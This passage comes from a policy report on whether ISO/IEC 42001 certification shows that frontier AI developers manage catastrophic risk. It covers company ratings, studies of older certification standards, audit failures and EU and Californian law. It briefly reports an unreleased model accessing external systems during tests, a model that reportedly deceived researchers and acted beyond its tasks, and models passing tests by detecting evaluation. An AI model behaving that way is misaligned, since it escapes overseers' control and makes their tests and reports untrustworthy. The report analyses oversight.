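| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 (D-) | Not rated |
| xAI | No | 0.65 (F) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 (F) | Not rated |
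| Mistral | No | 0.33 (F) | Not rated |
| NVIDIA | No | Not rated | 16% |
| Magic | No | Not rated | 11% |
| Naver | No | Not rated | 10% |
| Cohere | No | Not rated | 8% |

In the FLI index, the three developers with a link to a certificate outscored all six others. The pattern is much weaker in the framework scores. The five companies on CEPA's list average 25% and the other seven average 15%, but two of those seven, G42 and Meta, scored higher than Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the average for listed companies falls to 19%. The scores of listed companies differ by as much as 16 percentage points, more than the gap between the two averages. G42's score needs some caution because SaferAI contributed to the process of writing its framework.

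The FLI result is weak statistical evidence that certification separates stronger from weaker developers. If certificates had nothing to do with the ranking, the three certified companies would take the top three of nine places by chance only once in 84 times, but that calculation does not explain why they did well. It also depends on an uncertain classification of which companies are certified. Google DeepMind counts as certified only because another part of Google holds a certificate. CEPA's list may also be incomplete, and if Alibaba Cloud turned out to hold a certificate, the certified group would include a company with a D-.

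With so few companies, it is also impossible to separate certification from the traits that tend to accompany it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have large safety teams and many corporate customers, and either trait could explain both a high grade and a certificate. Openness could too, because a company that likes to show its work to outsiders may be more likely to answer surveys, publish its policies and hire an auditor. The five companies that answered the FLI survey took the top five places, and two of them, Meta and Z.ai, are not on CEPA's list.

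The two ratings are also not independent of each other, because the FLI used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for one of its six areas. Adding them would count some evidence twice.

Both ratings also have limitations that a certification audit might not. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies report and has too little public information to assess, for example, how much they spend on protecting model weights. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework includes a commitment but don't judge the commitment's quality. A certification auditor could examine a developer's security records, but few outsiders would learn the result.

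All twelve companies' frameworks scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Yet ISO/IEC 42001 requires a certified company to have risk criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the certified companies have more precise criteria that they keep private, their auditors accepted vague ones, or the certified system uses separate criteria that have little to do with the framework.

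Holding a certificate also did not consistently go with stronger safeguards in tests of the models themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much it would cost an attacker to bypass a model's safeguards and get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Google has a certificate that covers the Gemini app, and xAI is not on CEPA's list, but their models failed at a similar cost. Four models are too few to support a general conclusion, but they show that a company can hold a certificate and still release a model with weak safeguards against misuse.

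### What auditors might have caught

Specific events can show more clearly than ratings what a certification audit would probably find. Stelling and colleagues describe one case in which xAI departed from a published framework. The company had committed to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

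If xAI had been certified, with the framework inside its AI management system, an auditor should have caught a failure like the missing card. The auditor would only have needed to compare what xAI promised with what it had published. The missing card bears on whether staff followed the process, and certification might have added something useful here.

A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI omitted those thresholds from the final version, released in August 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 allows a developer to change its own criteria if it does so in a planned way, so an auditor who found a properly documented change would have had nothing to report.

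Certified developers have loosened their policies as well. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

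A company can change a policy without breaking it, and can have good reasons to do so. Stelling and colleagues note that when a company does not explain a change, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. Auditors could see the internal explanation, but they would normally need only a clear explanation and a manager's approval. The changes affect whether the policies are adequate, which the audit does not cover. Three of the four companies have a link to a certificate and the fourth is not on CEPA's list, so there is no sign here that certified developers keep their pledges any better.

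OpenAI's problems in August 2026 began with internal tests of an unreleased model's hacking ability. The company disclosed that the model had accessed external systems during those tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tightened network access and permissions, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and began preparing a new version of its safety framework. This appears to be the event that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* calls "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models online).

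An audit would probably not have predicted the incident. Auditors could have checked that OpenAI had rules for isolating models under test and that someone had approved the arrangements. To discover that a model could get out, they would have needed to attack the test environment themselves or hire someone to do it. After the incident, a surveillance audit could check whether OpenAI had found the cause and made the changes it announced, provided that the certificate covers internal testing, which is unclear from OpenAI's published scope. The incident is strong evidence that the containment was inadequate at the time, even if every engineer followed the procedure.

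In the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that the hacking ability of another model, Astra, had reached the level the company calls Critical. The company therefore slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches this level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

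Auditors could readily confirm this response by comparing the date of the test results with the dates the restrictions began, and by asking staff which activities had stopped. That would be good evidence that OpenAI followed its process when doing so was inconvenient, but it would not show whether the new restrictions were strong enough for a model with that ability.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

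This looks like a release gate working as intended, and an auditor could verify most of it from the test reports and the record of the decision. It is evidence that OpenAI follows its process, and some evidence that the process can meet OpenAI's own objectives. The decision is also a better signal than a certificate, because a developer whose safety process existed only for show might well pay for an audit but would be unlikely to give up a finished model a few weeks before launch.

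Even so, an audit could have ended the same way if OpenAI had released the model. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. If the leaders had overruled the group's advice to strengthen safeguards and properly recorded the decision, an auditor would have had trouble identifying a broken rule. The FLI index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the group.

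Suppose a certified developer had followed all its procedures, but many of its engineers came to believe that its strongest internal model was too dangerous to release. The engineers could be wrong, but they would know the model far better than a visiting auditor could, and their concern would be whether the procedures were adequate.

Auditors interview staff, so they might well hear these worries if the internal model were in scope. If the company had adopted the control on reporting concerns, the auditors could check whether anyone had investigated the reports. But they could not record a nonconformity just because experienced engineers thought the safeguards were too weak.

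## What studies of older management-system certificates found

ISO/IEC 42001 has existed only since December 2023, and too few AI developers are certified to measure whether certification makes a difference. AWS, one of the first large certificate holders, will not finish a three-year certification cycle until late 2027, so good studies of how certified AI developers perform are probably years away. Older management-system standards have enough certificate holders for statistical studies.

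The older standards cover quality (ISO 9001), the environment (ISO 14001), information security (ISO/IEC 27001), and workplace health and safety (OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001). Much of the research concerns editions that predate the clause structure these standards now share with ISO/IEC 42001, but the basic design was the same. An organisation sets its own objectives, writes procedures, keeps records, audits itself and pays an outside firm to check.

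### Selection and effect

Suppose certified factories have fewer injuries than uncertified ones. Preparing for the audit may have made them safer, which would be an effect of certification. Or their managers may have been careful to begin with, and careful managers may be more likely to seek a certificate. Economists call this second possibility selection. Both can happen at once, as in these invented figures for injuries per 100 workers in a year:

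| Group | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that get certified | 4 | 3.2 |
| Similar factories that do not | 4 | 4 |
| All uncertified factories | 5 | 5 |

After certification, the certified factories had 3.2 injuries, 36% fewer than the 5 at all the others. More than half of that gap existed before the factories hired auditors. Certification itself reduced injuries by 20%, from 4 to 3.2.

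A worker choosing between two factories can rely on the whole gap, because the reason the certified factory is safer doesn't matter to the worker. A government that wants to make certification compulsory should look only at the 20%, because a law would also cover careless factories that would never have volunteered.

To estimate a certificate's effect, researchers match each certified factory with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and injury record, then compare how the two change. The method fails if the two factories differ in a way nobody measured. For example, a factory might hire a safety-minded manager who applies for a certificate and repairs the machines in the same year. Researchers would then wrongly credit the certificate with the repairs.

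### Quality, survival and injuries

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than matched companies that did not adopt it. In the working-paper version, Levine and Toffel (2008) also found that sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at the surviving adopters. Injury rates at these companies fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

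One possible explanation for the last result is that adopters mainly prevented minor injuries, such as cuts and sprains. A few severe injuries can cost as much as a great many minor ones, so the injury rate could fall while costs stayed about the same. Chance is another possible explanation, because costs vary a lot from year to year.

ISO 9001 is about consistent products, so any effect on injuries is a side benefit. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* argues that the standard reduces injuries because some practices that cause faulty products also make work dangerous. Using data from 92 countries between 1993 and 2012, the study found that a 1% increase in a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% fall in its occupational injury rate. At that rate, doubling the certificates would correspond to an injury rate about 3% lower. The link was stronger where the law protected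 workers poorly. Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence than matched comparisons between companies, because a country where many firms seek certificates is probably changing in other ways too.

The best evidence that certified organisations are safer comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined private records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces that did not. The study also found that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses. After certification, workplaces had 20% fewer cases than a matched group, according to a summary by the certifier Bureau Veritas.

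Another certifier, BSI, puts the sample at roughly 300 certified establishments and writes that the research could "conclusively prove" that such a standard benefits an organisation. That is too strong, because matching cannot rule out that safety-minded managers both seek certification and run safer workplaces. BSI also has an interest in the claim, since it sells certificates. Viswanathan and colleagues more cautiously call their results "promising evidence" that the newer ISO 45001 will also distinguish safer workplaces. Their claim is more useful to an outsider interpreting a certificate, because it holds whether certification made the workplace safer or just identified one that was already safe.

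Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) also reached a favourable result in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*. They followed 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets and compared each firm's performance with what would have been expected without the certificate. Certified firms did better than expected on safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability.

Not every study has found such benefits. In a comparison of six Iranian companies, three with OHSAS 18001 certificates, only one certified company improved after certification, and injuries were no lower overall in certified years. Six companies are too few to rule out an improvement of 20%, but the result suggests that certification does not reliably make every workplace safer.

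### Pollution

Evidence on ISO 14001 is more divided. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. They compare the standard to a club whose members share its good reputation, a benefit a firm would not get by taking the same environmental measures alone.

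Facilities might enjoy the reputation a certificate brings without doing the work it requires. Potoski and Prakash examined this problem in *Covenants with weak swords*, whose title refers to ISO 14001's weak monitoring and penalties. Among more than 3,000 facilities that the US Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. So even a fairly weak system of audits may be enough to stop most certified facilities from shirking.

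Other studies have found no relationship between adopting ISO 14001 and environmental performance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list four of them, published between 2005 and 2015, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*. They suggest that averages may hide differences between clean and dirty facilities. A heavy polluter might seek a certificate to reduce public pressure and government inspections, in which case its emissions might stay the same or even rise.

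In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) examined how certification affected toxic releases by American makers of transport equipment. They estimated the effect separately at different levels of pollution. They also used an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to get certified but doesn't otherwise influence its pollution. They concluded that encouraging large firms to adopt the standard voluntarily might be an effective government strategy.

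When a standard lets each company choose its own goals, studies of it are likely to find mixed results, because the average effect depends on how ambitious the companies in each sample are. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets AI developers choose their own goals.

Heavy polluters may seek certificates for protection, and AI developers might do the same. A developer that the public distrusts has more to gain from an outside endorsement than one with a good reputation. If many developers applied for that reason, certified developers could be riskier than the rest, and outsiders who took a certificate as a sign of lower risk could be wrong.

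### Security breaches

ISO/IEC 27001 is the older standard closest to ISO/IEC 42001, and many AI developers hold both certificates. Most of the research on its effects is about financial performance. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen review several such studies in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026) and describe the findings as mixed. Tejay and Shoraka found no significant effect on the share prices of 32 American companies that announced certificates, and Hsu and colleagues found no benefit among 25 certified firms in Europe and the United States. However, Deane and colleagues found that share prices rose after 111 announcements, and Podrecca and colleagues found better profitability and labour productivity among 143 US-listed firms.

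*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) examined 76 certifications between 2001 and 2018 and found that the companies' shares did worse than expected afterward.

Share prices reflect what investors think a certificate is worth, including its cost and the sales it might bring, so investors could be right to welcome a certificate that wins contracts but prevents no attacks. This research appears to lack a matched comparison of breach rates like the one for workplace injuries.

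Such a comparison would be hard to do well, because companies often improve their security after a breach. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* explains that firms with more precautions therefore often appear to suffer more incidents. To correct for this, the study applied an instrumental variable, based on questions about a cybersecurity directive, to survey data from Israeli firms. After the correction, firms that adopted more security controls were less likely to suffer a breach.

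The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) shows this reaction to incidents directly. It interviewed the same organisations more than once and asked about five basic technical protections, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. Among organisations that had suffered a damaging incident, the rate of gaining all five was 2.5 times the rate of losing them, compared with 1.1 times among organisations with no incident.

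Adherence to a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, hardly depended on earlier incidents, with ratios of 1.6 and 1.5. Organisations that have recently been attacked seem to add protections without being much more likely to follow a standard. The survey asked whether organisations adhered to a standard, not whether they held a certificate, so the 17% of businesses that reported adhering to ISO/IEC 27001 probably include some that have never been audited.

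ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to select and operate security controls, so it probably prevents some breaches when certified companies use those controls every day. Equifax, the American credit bureau, held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in 2017 when attackers obtained the personal data of more than 147 million people. The standard required the company to watch for new vulnerabilities and respond to them, but its staff had not fixed a known flaw. Some of its subsidiaries had relied on the certificate for assurance and failed to conduct proper security reviews of their own.

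### Certified on paper

Researchers use the terms "ceremonial adoption" and "decoupling" for cases where an organisation obtains a certificate but carries on working much as before. Staff can show the procedures to an auditor, but the procedures have little influence on daily work.

Olivier Boiral, a Canadian management researcher, studied nine certified organisations in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007). In interviews, people at some of them described a gap between the official environmental system and their daily work, and some of the activity around certification served mainly to show outsiders that the organisation conformed. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. Both groups held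 the same certificate, so an outsider could not have used it to tell them apart.

The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot inspect everything a large organisation does, so they increasingly inspect its systems for controlling itself. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit, with more records, clearer procedures and neater trails of signatures. Power argued that such audits can become rituals that reassure the public without revealing much about the quality of the work. A developer might, for example, replace an expert's long, untidy discussion of a model's dangers with a form with a score and a signature, which would be easier to audit but might lead to a worse decision.

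In the injury studies, certified workplaces had 20% fewer injuries than matched uncertified ones, which would be surprising if certification were only a ritual, as Power argues. A defender of Power's view could attribute the gap to unmeasured differences between the workplaces, but would then need to identify them.

A better reply comes from research on more thorough auditing. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, studied audits of American public companies, which include tests of the computer systems behind the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US regulator, inspects the auditors and sometimes finds that they have tested those systems badly. Clients of auditors who then improved their testing were significantly less likely to suffer data breaches. Because the regulator's inspections prompted the improvement, the result is hard to explain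 by careful companies choosing careful auditors.

So audits can prevent harm, even harm that is not their main subject. But Liu's result also supports part of Power's criticism, because the deficient auditors' clients had been audited too. For ISO/IEC 42001, accreditation bodies would have to take on the regulator's role, and their programmes for this standard are very new.

### The Ali Enterprises fire

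On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed nearly 300 workers. *Factory cleared for safety before deaths* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that many were trapped behind locked exits. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received certification to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety.

Social Accountability International (SAI), which owns the standard, confirmed in its *Q & A* that the Italian certification body RINA had issued the certificate on 20 August. SAI's sister organisation, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), had accredited RINA, so the failure happened within an accredited system. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, RINA never visited the factory. It used a local subcontractor, RI&CA, which SAAS had not accredited and which had a reputation for approving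 an unusually high share of Pakistani factories.

It is less clear whether the factory met the standard on the day of the audit. RINA maintains that it did, and that photographs taken after the fire show very different conditions from those the auditors saw about two months earlier. A man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers "were only installed on the days that auditors would visit".

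These accounts are compatible. If managers put up extinguishers for the visit and took them down afterwards, the auditors could have accurately described what they saw and still learned almost nothing about the factory's normal condition. In 2020, a court in Karachi convicted two men of setting the factory on fire, but arson does not explain why so many workers could not get out.

The German clothing retailer KiK, which bought from the factory, wrote in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings were left. KiK said that these audits and the SA8000 certificate led it to place its orders "in doubtlessness and good faith". But each additional audit would have been good evidence only if it could detect something the earlier ones had missed, and four audits that all rely on scheduled visits can miss the same problem.

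ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for AI certifiers, addresses one of these weaknesses by prohibiting them from outsourcing their audits. Staged compliance is harder to prevent, since an AI developer that knew the audit dates could, for example, restrict access to a model only during the week of the audit.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for security audits. In 2026, an anonymous group accused it of fabricating evidence for ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports. American accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports on companies' security controls, outside the ISO system. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve was also accused of sending customers to audit firms that "rubber-stamped reports".

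The group, which calls itself DeepDelver, writes as former customers who were surprised by how little work they had to do. DeepDelver alleges in *Delve* that customers mostly signed template documents and clicked "save", and that Delve acted as the auditor by drafting assessments and tests in advance. That would defeat the purpose of an outside audit, whose conclusions are supposed to depend on what the auditor finds.

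WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, including the same typing error. Such similarity across hundreds of companies would be hard to explain if auditors had examined each one separately, even though some repetition is normal because auditors use standard wording for standard tests.

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the allegations and called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. WeMoral reports that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company and that a class action followed. This suggests that people with something at stake took the allegations seriously, but it doesn't prove that the allegations are true.

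It is also unclear whether any accredited certification body issued the disputed ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. If none did, the case would mainly be a reason to check accreditation before trusting a certificate. If any did, the problem would be more serious, because the accreditors would have failed to notice that auditors were copying their audit conclusions.

In either case, the confidentiality of audit reports would have helped hide the problem, because a customer who receives one convincing report cannot know that 492 other companies have the same one. The same would be true of ISO/IEC 42001, where outsiders usually see the certificate but not the report.

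### What carries over to catastrophic AI risk

The studies give some reason to expect certified AI developers to be better run than uncertified ones, and perhaps to have fewer ordinary failures, such as data leaks or skipped checks. They provide much less evidence about catastrophes because of how researchers obtained the results.

Workplace injuries are common enough for a study to detect whether certification reduces them. Suppose researchers followed 300 certified factories for a year, each with 200 workers, and such factories normally had 3 injuries per 100 workers per year. The researchers would expect about 1,800 injuries if certification had no effect and 1,440 if it reduced injuries by 20%. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance.

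If six AI developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be a 55% chance that none of them caused one in ten years. If certification reduced each developer's risk by a fifth, that chance would rise to 62%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether certification had worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need data from a combined 35,000 or so years of operation by certified developers, and as many by uncertified ones.

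The rarity of catastrophes is a problem for developers as well as for researchers. A factory manager whose new guard rail fails to prevent falls will find out within months, and the management system requires the manager to investigate and try something else. Much of the benefit of certification probably comes from finding and correcting such failures. A developer whose safeguards against biological weapons are too weak may see no sign of it until the first disaster, and could have several clean audits before then.

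Lo and colleagues found that the gains from OHSAS 18001 were larger in firms with more complexity and tighter coupling, meaning roughly that their operations had many interacting parts and that trouble in one part spread quickly to others. A frontier developer fits that description well. If the same pattern holds for AI management systems, their benefits could be larger than the average study suggests. However, Lo and colleagues measured the ordinary performance of manufacturers, and a firm can become better at handling everyday trouble without becoming better at preventing a disaster it has never experienced.

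Whether reducing common faults also reduces extreme ones depends on whether they have the same causes. Some probably do. Leaving old passwords active risks both a small data leak and the theft of a powerful model's weights, so an audit that fixes the habit reduces both risks. Other dangers have little to do with everyday discipline. If a model behaves well in tests because it can detect that it is being tested, staff could follow every procedure and still release it. A developer might halve its routine faults without reducing that danger, and its improving record could make people more confident in its safety.

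Researchers could still learn something by studying events that are more common than catastrophes and more closely related to them than staff injuries or late paperwork. They could compare how often certified and uncertified developers release models without the promised tests, how quickly they fix safeguards that outsiders have broken, or how often models gain access to systems they shouldn't during testing. Developers would have to report these events consistently, including the embarrassing ones. Injury research has an advantage here, since Viswanathan and colleagues could use a government agency's data instead of relying on what each company chose to publish.

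Even a large, well-measured improvement would not show that certified companies are safe enough. A factory with 20% fewer injuries than similar factories may still be dangerous if the whole industry is dangerous. Similarly, certified AI developers could be safer than their rivals and still take risks that few people outside the companies would accept.

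## What weight laws and regulators give the certificate

If a government had studied the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and accepted it as proof that a developer controls catastrophic risk, outsiders would have some reason to accept it too, because regulators may have to answer for accepting too little evidence. The European Union has compared the standard with its own law in some detail. AI legislation in California and Colorado refers to standards, but in very different ways.

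### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act states these requirements in broad terms and relies on technical standards for the detail. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities.

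Suppose Birch, the hypothetical developer with loose risk criteria, also sells a tool that screens job applications, and a regulator doubts that Birch's quality controls meet the Act. If Birch had followed a harmonised standard on quality management, the regulator would have to show what was wrong. With only ISO/IEC 42001, Birch could offer its audit records as evidence, but it would have to persuade the regulator that its controls met each legal requirement.

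To create a harmonised standard, the European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write the text. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it then reviews the text. If the review is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations worldwide, not through this process, and published it before the EU had adopted the Act. In January 2024, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) expected the European standards organisations to adopt the text, which would "therefore gain the status of a harmonised European standard". The first half of that prediction came true when CEN approved the text in March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. National standards bodies had until September to make it a national standard.

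But adoption does not bring the presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's FAQ, a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal has an annex that matches legal requirements to its clauses. The contents list of the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 shows only the original four annexes, and none of them does this. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that it conforms to a European standard on AI management without gaining any presumption that it complies with the EU AI Act.

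### Risks to the organisation and risks to people

The Commission's main objection to relying on ISO/IEC 42001 is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, while the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, makes this objection and describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act".

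Birch's screening tool could easily harm applicants while the risk to Birch's own objectives looked small. If the tool wrongly rejected older applicants, few of them would ever find out, and Birch's customers might still be happy with the people they hired. The harm to the rejected applicants would be the same whether or not they complained.

The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 also define risk differently. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) explains that the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. Under ISO's definition, a late product launch and a user's attempt to make a weapon are both risks, so a company could enter them in the same register and weigh one against the other. The Act's definition leaves less room for this, because a late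 launch does not injure anyone.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment that covers harm to individuals and societies, so the Joint Research Centre's criticism applies less to it than it would to a standard that considered only business losses. But the risk assessment still starts from the company's own AI objectives.

This difference probably matters even more for catastrophes than for hiring. A developer can lose at most the value of the whole company, while a pandemic could cost the public many times that amount. A developer that rated risks by the threat to its own objectives would therefore underestimate the largest risks most.

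The Commission's presentation also criticises ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, for focusing on organisations more than products, containing much guidance but few requirements, and covering technical matters incompletely. The criticism about guidance fits ISO/IEC 23894 better, since ISO/IEC 42001 has plenty of requirements. The criticism about products is harder to answer. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before they put it on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on testing, but a company can exclude that control if its risk assessment supports doing so.

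Article 9 also sets an order for dealing with risks. A provider must first eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, then add protective measures for those that remain, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company choose how to treat its risks. If the Article 9 order applied to the weapons risk of Birch's general-purpose model, Birch could not go straight to monitoring its users if it could remove the dangerous knowledge from the model instead.

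The standard can still help a company comply with the Act. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards then under consideration already covered part of what the Act requires. The Joint Research Centre's brief also says that ISO/IEC 42001 has some relevant clauses that a European standard could refer to. A certified company should already have done some of the paperwork, but as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out, certification does not automatically mean compliance.

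### The European quality-management standard

The European Trade Union Confederation, ETUC (2024), reported that the joint committee of CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC chose to write its own standards on risk management and trustworthiness rather than develop them with ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context". The committee also started work on a quality-management standard for the Act.

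That standard is EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a way for providers of high-risk systems to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. According to the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert, the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. The Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

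EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both cover how a company runs itself. In a July webinar, BSI (2026) described EN 18286 as "regulation-born" because its structure follows Article 17 instead of the usual pattern for management systems. BSI's comparison shows that Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment, which neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 supplies. Article 17 also covers reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities, whereas the incident control in ISO/IEC 42001 covers communication with users. BSI benefits if companies believe they need both standards, but CEPA also concludes that the two overlap and are not interchangeable.

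The presumption will not matter much for a while. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk obligations, and Dhiman gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The standard meant to support the Act's risk management requirements, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft in the summer of 2026.

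A company that followed EN 18286 perfectly would still show little about catastrophic risk from a frontier model. The high-risk rules cover systems built for listed uses. These include some systems whose failure could kill many people, such as those that help run a power grid, but a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous whether or not it is built into a system for a listed use. The Joint Research Centre's brief notes that the Commission's request for standards excludes the Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models.

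### What the Code of Practice adds

Those separate obligations are the part of the Act that deals most directly with catastrophic risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission has endorsed a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help them comply. The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to address four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. ISO/IEC 42001 does not specifically require companies to assess any of these four.

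Under Commitment 4 of the Code, a developer must also state and justify its criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and the developer must allow a safety margin. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. A certified company also needs risk criteria, but the standard does not require them to be measurable or to include a safety margin.

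"Acceptable with monitoring" might be enough for Birch to get a certificate. Under the Code, Birch would have to specify how much help with biological weapons its model could give before the risk became unacceptable, and explain why monitoring was enough below that point. It would have to send this reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Birch would still propose its own limits, and they might be generous. But the AI Office has legal powers and could object, so the Code comes closer to testing whether the limits are adequate than an audit against criteria that Birch alone has chosen.

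The Code is also more specific about who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that Commitment 8 requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee the risk of biological misuse, an executive might own it, a risk team might monitor it, and internal auditors might check the others' work. A developer must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. A team cannot test a large model properly if the company has reserved all its chips for training the next one.

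A certificate would help a signatory most here. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign roles and provide resources, and an auditor will have checked that it did. A developer could reasonably show the AI Office its audit report as evidence of this. The report would be less useful for showing that responsibility was divided well, because the standard lets the executive launching a product also accept its remaining risk.

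According to the Commission's FAQ, the presumption of conformity is "unique to harmonised standards", so even a developer that follows the whole Code does not receive it. It would be odd for regulators to give more weight to a general certificate than to a code written for these risks.

### California's duty to explain

California's SB 53, which deals directly with catastrophic risk, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices.

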